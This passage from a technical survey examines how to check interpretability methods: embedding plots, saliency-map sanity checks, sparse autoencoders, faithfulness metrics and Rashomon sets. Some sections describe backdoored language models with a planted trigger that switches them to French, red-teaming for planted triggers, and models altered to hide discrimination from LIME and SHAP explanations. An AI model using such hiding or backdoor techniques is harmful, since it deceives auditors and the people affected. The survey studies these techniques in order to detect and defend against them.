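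Preservation scores measure the distortion more directly. Trustworthiness is high when neighbours in the plot were also neighbours in the original space, and continuity is high when original neighbours remain neighbours in the plot. *The Shape of Addition* reports a trustworthiness of 0.995 out of 1 for UMAP and 0.991 for t-SNE. But both scores use only the order of the neighbours, and adding a constant to all squared distances leaves that order unchanged. In the worked example, the plot would get the same trustworthiness whether the clusters were three times as far apart or only 0.4 per cent farther apart. Good scores can show that a plot has mostly kept the right neighbours, but they can't show that the gaps in it match distances in the original space.

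A single score also can't show where the plot is distorted. The software package in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* displays local distortion on the plot. Susam and Mu let a language model adjust the settings over several rounds, using the plot, several scores, and cluster trees for the original and plotted data. This saves work, but a model biased toward clear pictures could select exaggerated ones.

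When an expected cluster is missing, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, examine the neighbour network before the program draws anything. Their method needs labels, such as topics. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between points $i$ and $j$, the precision of point $i$ is

$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ with the same label}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

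where the sums cover the points linked to $i$. Recall is the share of all points with the same label that $i$ links to. If sentences about sport mostly link to sentences about politics, precision is low and no layout can separate the topics. Either the hidden states don't separate them or the number of neighbours is badly chosen. If the network does separate the topics but the plot doesn't, the fault lies in the drawing step.

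The most direct check for a visible cluster is to look for it in the full hidden states. A silhouette score calculated there would immediately expose the shifted data, because it would be 0.004 instead of 0.67. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running clustering or classification on the two-dimensional coordinates, because the algorithm would also pick up the plot's artefacts. However, they list finding easy ways to verify visible clusters among the field's open problems.

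A low score in the original space doesn't prove that a cluster is false, since noise in many dimensions also hides real clusters. New inputs can help settle the question. An analyst who thinks a layer separates sport from politics can collect new sentences on both topics and check, in the full hidden states, whether each one is closer to the earlier sentences on its own topic than to those on the other. If nearly all are, the separation is real, even if the distances are small.

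## Testing whether the picture depends on the model

If an explanation stays the same after someone scrambles a model's learned parameters, it can't be explaining anything the model learned. An analyst can test for this, even without knowing what the correct picture looks like, by making the picture for both the trained model and a scrambled copy and comparing the two. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into what became the standard randomisation tests for saliency maps.

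### Scrambling the weights or the labels

One test replaces a trained classifier's weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researchers randomized the top layer, which produces the class scores, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the lowest layer, drawing a new map at each stage. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. Their largest model was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from the mid-2010s. The others were small networks for MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

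The other test scrambles the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 3. The researchers trained networks until their answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising the images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. This test covered only the digits and the clothing.

| Method | Map after scrambling the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
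|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still covered most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stayed, signs changed | Digit still visible, signs changed |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that such a map may still reflect the network's architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network responds to the structure of an image. But it can't help anyone debug a particular trained model.

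The results for shuffled labels are harder to interpret. The background of an MNIST image is always black, so a network that memorises the images has to tell them apart by the strokes. A faithful map of that network would highlight the digit too.

### An edge detector with no model

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no classifier and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on three photographs and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The closest matches were the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had barely changed when the model was given random weights. An edge detector can draw a bird's outline without a classifier, yet a viewer who sees that outline in a saliency map may well conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

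A network with one layer shows how this can happen. It slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the slope of the output for pixel $p$ is

$$\text{slope}_p = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{p \to q}$$

where $N(p)$ is the block of nine positions centred on $p$, and $w_{p \to q}$ is the weight that multiplies pixel $p$ when the filter is centred on $q$. The value of $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at $q$ lets the signal through and 0 if it doesn't. In a flat area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same slope. Near an edge, some are 1 and others 0, and the slope varies from pixel to pixel. The edges therefore stand out even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

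### Why Integrated Gradients both passed and failed

Different measures led to opposite conclusions about Integrated Gradients. After the researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, and the absolute values of the old and new attributions remained rank-correlated. But with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

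The reason is that Integrated Gradients multiplies an average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Scrambling the weights changes the slope but leaves the photograph as it was. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the baseline is black, and every average slope is 1. After scrambling, two of the slopes become −1:

| Pixel | Brightness | Attribution, trained | Attribution, scrambled |
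|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the correlation is only 0.2, and with thousands of pixels and random signs it would be close to zero. A heatmap of absolute values would look the same for both networks, whereas a blue-and-red map would show B and C changing colour. Whether a viewer can tell a trained network from a scrambled one therefore depends on whether the map shows signs.

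In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by removing the multiplication. Without it, the Integrated Gradients map for an Inception network looked random from about the third scrambled layer onwards. Its structural similarity to the original map, a measure based on local patterns of brightness, was about half that of the version with multiplication.

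Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The maps changed with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word or piece of a word by a long list of numbers, and the program adds up the attributions for the whole list to get one colour. Positive and negative values largely cancel, and the list has no visible outline that could survive. The results are averages over only ten inputs, but they show that a verdict on a method for images may not hold for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare their maps with and without the multiplication.

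### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps may be similar because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

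In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests it on. They therefore want to compare maps over several tasks in which the same image could occur:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

$S(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. Adebayo and colleagues used only the usual task for each dataset. For Guided Backpropagation on MNIST, the difference between $S(x; M_t)$ and $S(x; M')$ is close to zero.

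Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random network would. In the simplest task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. On intact digits, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from a random network's.

A harder task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso next to a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, so the baboon was irrelevant. After the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-18 to about 77 per cent accuracy, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. The two methods highlighted both photographs for a random network and for ResNet-18 before fine-tuning.

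This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation responds to learned weights, so calling it independent of the model is too strong. But the evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores. For ordinary photographs, such as one of a single centred bird, the method still produces nearly the same picture from a trained network and a scrambled one. Yona and Greenfeld think the redesigned test may be too weak to help anyone choose between the two methods, since both pass it.

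### The choice of network and similarity measure

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that the network mattered more than the method. They tested models that draw boxes around objects and name them, and judged the saliency maps by eye on 15 images. Guided Backpropagation got the same high score as Integrated Gradients on EfficientDet-D0 but did much worse on the older Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation's special rule never applies and the method becomes the plain gradient.

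With random weights, Faster R-CNN's maps showed a checkerboard pattern that raised their structural similarity to the original maps. Anyone relying on the score alone would have overestimated how much of the original explanation had survived.

The choice of measure also matters for newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. When only the final classification layer was random, the rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves. A researcher who sets a pass mark can therefore reach different conclusions depending on which correlation they use.

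*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), among others, criticizes the top-down order. One difficulty is that scrambling only the top layer leaves the lower layers trained. They still respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the sky, so a faithful map of the partly scrambled network might also highlight the bird. Similar maps early in the cascade are therefore weaker evidence against a method than similar maps at the end.

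### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

It is easy to design a useless method that passes this test. For example, a program could use the model's weights only as the seed for a pattern of random dots. The same model would always give the same dots and a scrambled model would give completely different ones, so the program would pass perfectly without explaining anything. A method that ranked the pixels in reverse order of relevance could also pass.

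The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. It describes SmoothGrad as a curious case, which passes because random weights change its map so much, although what remains is a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

A related check keeps the model intact and changes the class. If a map shows why a network favours "husky", the map for a competing class should usually look different. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared maps for each network's most probable and second most probable classes on correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, they measured the share of the top 5 per cent of pixels that the two maps had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half.

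The results on ImageNet for four convolutional networks were:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Grad-CAM had passed the tests with random weights and labels, but on three of these networks it did not reliably distinguish the two leading classes. Its maps can therefore depend on the model and still show little about why the model scored one class higher than another.

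CASE is Williamson and colleagues' own method. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and subtracts the component along the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with that class. Since this removes what the classes share, the low overlap is largely a result of the method's design.

The pass mark is also generous. Two random maps would share only about 5 per cent of their top pixels, so a method can pass with nine times the overlap expected by chance. But high overlap isn't always an error, because some evidence, such as a dog's snout, can count for both classes.

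The methods all passed on DenseNet because of the layer the researchers chose. They had used its last convolutional layer, where on average fewer than 20 channels were active for each class. When they switched to the final normalisation layer, where the typical number was about 1,050, only Score-CAM and CASE passed. An author could therefore make a method look good by choosing a layer on which it passes.

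### Interpretable features in untrained language models

Language models provide a striking version of the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on both trained and scrambled models. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scrambled them in several ways:

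- They replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words as they enter the model.
- They used the model exactly as it was before training began.

As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

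For each autoencoder, another language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a text had activated that feature. In the largest Pythia model, the score curves for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and scrambled versions was wider in the smallest model, where the scrambled versions did worse.

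A scrambled model can produce readable features because it still represents the same word similarly each time. One autoencoder feature from a scrambled model responded to "small", and another to "tasks". The strongest examples for either feature would look convincing, but the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

The labels could also be wrong. One feature's top examples contained "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

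Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on word $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many words and were well explained by their labels. Features from scrambled models mostly responded to only one or a few words. The result shows that a high average score for readable labels isn't evidence of learned computation. Given this difference between trained and scrambled models, it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

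### Scrambling the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but constrained the autoencoder. Each autoencoder feature has a direction that it adds to the reconstructed activations. In the version that did best, every direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features.

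| Measure | Constrained autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The constrained autoencoder is less random than it sounds, so the usual scores may be more informative than these numbers suggest. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, and training could freely determine which inputs activated each feature. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. When they instead fixed what activates each feature, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 for readability, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Training clearly matters, although the headline scores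 barely reflect some of what it adds.

An experiment with artificial data is more damaging, because the correct features were known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common features.

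### Comparing a result with many scrambled models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from an experiment in 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper proposes to guard against similar false findings in AI by repeating an analysis on many scrambled models. If $T$ is the score of an explanation and $B$ is the number of scrambled models, the p-value is

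$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of scrambled models that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

A result has a p-value of about 0.01 if none of 100 scrambled models matches it, and about 0.08 if seven do.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's hidden states. Researchers often plot a probe's accuracy layer by layer to show where a network represents that property. When probes were used to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, they did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the 100 scrambled versions. Words such as "awful" are presumably detectable even in random layers. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a study with more than the 1,000 sentences used here might find a significant difference.

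Other properties gave clearer evidence of learning. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did better than the scrambled versions. For the latitude and longitude of place names, the probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance using only the embeddings of Pythia-160m, and about 38 per cent using scrambled later layers. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the scrambled ones.

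The place-name test kept the trained embeddings and scrambled only the layers after them. Scrambling everything would also have removed what the embeddings had learned, so this test isolates what the later layers add. An author therefore has to report which parts of the model were scrambled.

For attribution methods, the paper suggests scoring a map by how well its attributions correlate with the measured effects of changing the features. A trained classifier's map would then have to match those effects better than scrambled classifiers' maps match theirs, and a sharp outline of the bird would not raise the score by itself.

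## Testing whether the picture predicts the model's behaviour

A saliency map that changes whenever the model's weights change can still be useless for predicting what the model will do, which is what many readers want it for. A doctor who sees a hospital tag highlighted on an X-ray expects the diagnosis to change if someone crops the tag out. A loan applicant who sees a long positive bar for income expects a higher income to improve their chances of approval. Researchers can check such expectations by altering the input and running the model again.

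### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can do no better than guessing at these predictions. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
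- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Two models with a single feature $x$ show the problem. Both output 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 1 at the input, $x = 1$. Model A's output rises in a straight line between these points, while Model B's rises to 1.2 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls to 1.

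| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output at $x = 0.9$ | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Output at $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution at $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at $x = 1$ | 1 | −2 |
| Output at $x = 1.1$, if the trend continues | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. If the output is an applicant's chance of getting a loan, raising $x$ increases that chance under model A and reduces it under model B. The applicant can't tell from the attribution which model the bank uses.

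The general proof works the same way. Whatever a model does near the input, changing its function farther away, where the baseline lies, can give the attribution any value. So for any two behaviours that a reader wants to tell apart, there are two models that differ in exactly that respect and have the same attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose a reader looks only at the attributions and decides whether to reject the hypothesis that raising a feature raises the output. Specificity is the chance of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method,

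$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A reader who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the input. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about. The possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions show how the output will change.

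Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem limits what a reader can conclude from their results. Sarpong and Commey describe it differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

The plain gradient avoids the problem for very small changes, because it measures the slope, which is what the reader is asking about. The gradient is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. It can also fail for larger changes, since the slope at one point doesn't show where the curve turns.

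### How often this happens in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may rarely produce models like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One of their simple families includes $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the baseline values are centred on 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution at $x = 1$ is $0.25a - 1$, while the slope there is $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 per cent of the time.

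They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples for each. They moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the network's output. Then they checked whether the attribution could have predicted both which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

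SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods than it may seem, because the test treated single pixels as features and sampled ten per image. Few people read a heatmap one pixel at a time, and a map can be right about a region even if it is wrong about individual pixels.

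Integrated Gradients correctly divides up the change from the baseline for both one-feature models, and a defender could also reply that it was only meant to do that, not to predict small changes. But people do use attributions to predict such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured survival benefit, a conclusion that an attribution of zero doesn't justify either.

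### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of a feature, and an auditor wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the change must occur over a distance of at least 0.01, a fifth of the 0.05 interval. A random query then has at least a 20 per cent chance of landing where the output has changed. Eleven random queries would detect the effect more than 91 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

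The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 to detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time. An auditor who already suspects the watermark could cover it and run the model once. That works only for a suspected cue, so maps could still help suggest where to look.

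### Deletion and insertion tests

The most common faithfulness tests also alter the input, but they use the map to decide what to alter. *RISE* (2018), which introduced an attribution method that hides random parts of an image, also proposed two such tests. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the top few with a baseline value, such as black, and record the probability of the class.
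3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is gone.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area means that the probability fell quickly, which counts in the map's favour. Here are made-up results for two maps of the same photograph:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
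| Map 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting from an empty image and adding the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. The contrastive scores for questions such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are variants of the deletion test.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the deletion test favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while the insertion test favours maps that spread importance more widely. Making the paper's own maps finer improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper's method did best on deletion, and the RISE method did best on insertion.

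A more basic objection is that a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike any image in the network's training data. The probability may fall because the removed pixels mattered, or just because the image is strange. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this problem is by scoring more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with various replacements for the removed pixels, including noise, a constant colour, the local average and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement.

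Even for a linear model, whoever designs the test can change which map scores best by choosing how to replace a feature's value. Suppose the model's output is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (0.1, 1). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 0.3 for $x_1$ and by 1 for $x_2$, so the best map ranks $x_2$ first, as gradient times input does. Lowering a feature by 0.1 instead reduces the output by 0.3 for $x_1$ and by 0.1 for $x_2$, so the best map ranks $x_1$ first, as the plain gradient does. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models, replacement with zero favours gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, while added noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad.

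Insertion rankings were much more stable, but only because about 80 per cent of the insertion score built up while the image was still very unlike the training data. The test therefore mostly measures how quickly a map turns a strange image into a normal one. Most of the deletion score builds up while the image is still fairly normal, so deletion results are easier to interpret even though they are less stable.

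Every replacement that Picard and colleagues tried either removed information poorly or produced unfamiliar images. With most of them, the network still confidently named a class after the whole photograph had been replaced. Picard and colleagues propose using feature visualisation to create a replacement image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive. This removed information better and produced less unfamiliar images, but networks can process such synthetic images very differently from photographs. The replacement also depends on the network, so a comparison between networks would measure each one against a different standard.

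### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In every image, the researchers remove the pixels that a method ranks highest. They then train a new network on the altered images, so that such images are familiar to it, and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. If accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels held information that the network couldn't get elsewhere. On artificial data where the useless features were known, accuracy stayed flat until the test began removing informative features.

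*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better. But the researchers' own method did about as well as Grad-CAM when they smoothed its maps, so part of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from its blurriness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

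The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a perfect map of a handwritten 7 marks exactly the strokes, and the test paints those pixels grey, the image now contains a grey 7. A retrained network can read it easily, so accuracy stays high and the perfect map gets a poor score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shape alone held almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. Its remedy, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the shape harder to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this works only for images, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

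The strongest objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model, and this is true however the holes are filled. For the made-up classifier that recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass, so the test removes it. The new network learns to recognise the cow's shape instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map fails the test. ROAR measures whether pixels carry information that some network could need, which is useful to know about a dataset but doesn't show what the original network relied on.

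### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by building a model whose behaviour they already know. They add an artificial cue to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the map shows the cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether models relied on a spurious cue when classifying X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model "spurious" if this moved more than 85 per cent of the images into the class associated with the cue, and "normal" if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

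They then compared maps by structural similarity, on which they regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Good result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
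| Normal model on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on a tagged image | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal models on an untagged image | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the ideal map of the tag slightly more (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71). Guided Backpropagation scored highest for finding the tag but also had the most false alarms, as expected of a method that mostly traces outlines. The similarity measure may have exaggerated the false alarms, since the ideal map is mostly blank and any sparse map will resemble it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

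The last row of the table simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert the engineer to the tag. The numbers clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation, because the other methods produced fairly different maps for the two models. But the engineer couldn't see that difference without a normal model to compare against, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

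Synthetic pictures could help here, since they don't depend on the engineer having the right photograph. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tests whether such pictures help people discover planted triggers, which are hidden cues that make a model misbehave.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. The researchers put a coloured patch on some of the dogs in a training set of dogs, ships and cars, then showed the model ships with the same patch. They varied how many of the training dogs had the patch to change how strongly the model depended on it. As more dogs had the patch, more of the top 10 per cent of the map fell inside it. A map that only traced sharp edges would not be expected to follow this trend, so the trend is better evidence than one successful example.

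*LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a feature with a high attribution does not necessarily control a model's behaviour. It studies language models with a planted trigger that makes them switch to French. The researchers multiplied the activation of each feature of a sparse autoencoder by the gradient to estimate how much the feature favoured French over English. They also switched features off or amplified them to test their actual effect. In a late layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, three features ranked among the top 20 attributions on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of the prompts. The paper uses this layer to illustrate its warning, because a late feature can help to produce the French words without affecting whether the model switches language.

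Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because real cues may be more diffuse than a square patch. Benchmarks such as *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore apply many small tests with known answers. *XAI-Units* argues that without known answers, most scores show only roughly how a method compares with its competitors.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

A bank with several models that perform about equally well, known as a Rashomon set, might use explanations to avoid one that discriminates. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) examined whether faithfulness scores would support that choice.

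Rawal and colleagues ran their test on credit and crime data, using models that decided by race or gender but that an attacker had altered to hide this. LIME and SHAP query a model with unrealistic combinations of features. The altered models used a harmless decoy feature on those combinations but still discriminated on realistic cases. Rawal and colleagues wrote some explanations that named the protected feature and others that named a decoy, then checked which ones each score ranked higher.

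Two of the scores, PGI and PGU, came from earlier work. PGI changes the features that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes, so a higher score is better. PGU does the same with the unimportant features, so a lower score is better. PGI rated a decoy better than the correct explanation in 3 of the 10 tests, and PGU did not rate the correct explanation better than a decoy in 7. In one credit test, PGI was 0.148 for the decoy and 0.032 for the correct explanation. Both scores query the model with altered inputs, and the attack exploits this.

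Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, made no mistakes. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the case being explained. In the same credit test, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the decoy 0.68.

This is a useful defence against that particular attack, but the test was easy for AXE because each model relied on a single feature. The score also has a serious limitation, because the only information it uses about a model is the model's predictions for the dataset. Any explanation therefore gets the same score for two models that agree on every case. If every cow in the data stands on grass, AXE can't distinguish a model that uses the cow from one that uses the grass. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, so the experiment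 didn't test any produced by actual methods.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a more direct check. If the explanations of two models rank different features first, changing each model's top feature should affect that model's output more than the other's. For the census models with marital status and education as their respective top features, changing marital status should affect the first model more, and changing education should affect the second more. If neither happens, the difference between the explanations doesn't reflect a difference in behaviour. Like PGI, this check depends on altered inputs, so the same kind of attack could defeat it.

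### When the scores disagree

Faithfulness scores, which were meant to settle disagreements between explanations, also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three of them on tabular data. These were PGI; an ablation score, which disturbs features in order of importance and measures the loss of accuracy; and a distance score, which is best for the explanations most similar to all the others.

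One test started with correct explanations of a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases. Any sound score should get steadily worse as that share grows, but only the ablation score did. The distance score did not start to fall steadily until half of the explanations were wrong, and PGI went up and down. On four real datasets, the rankings of explanations from SHAP and Integrated Gradients showed little consensus.

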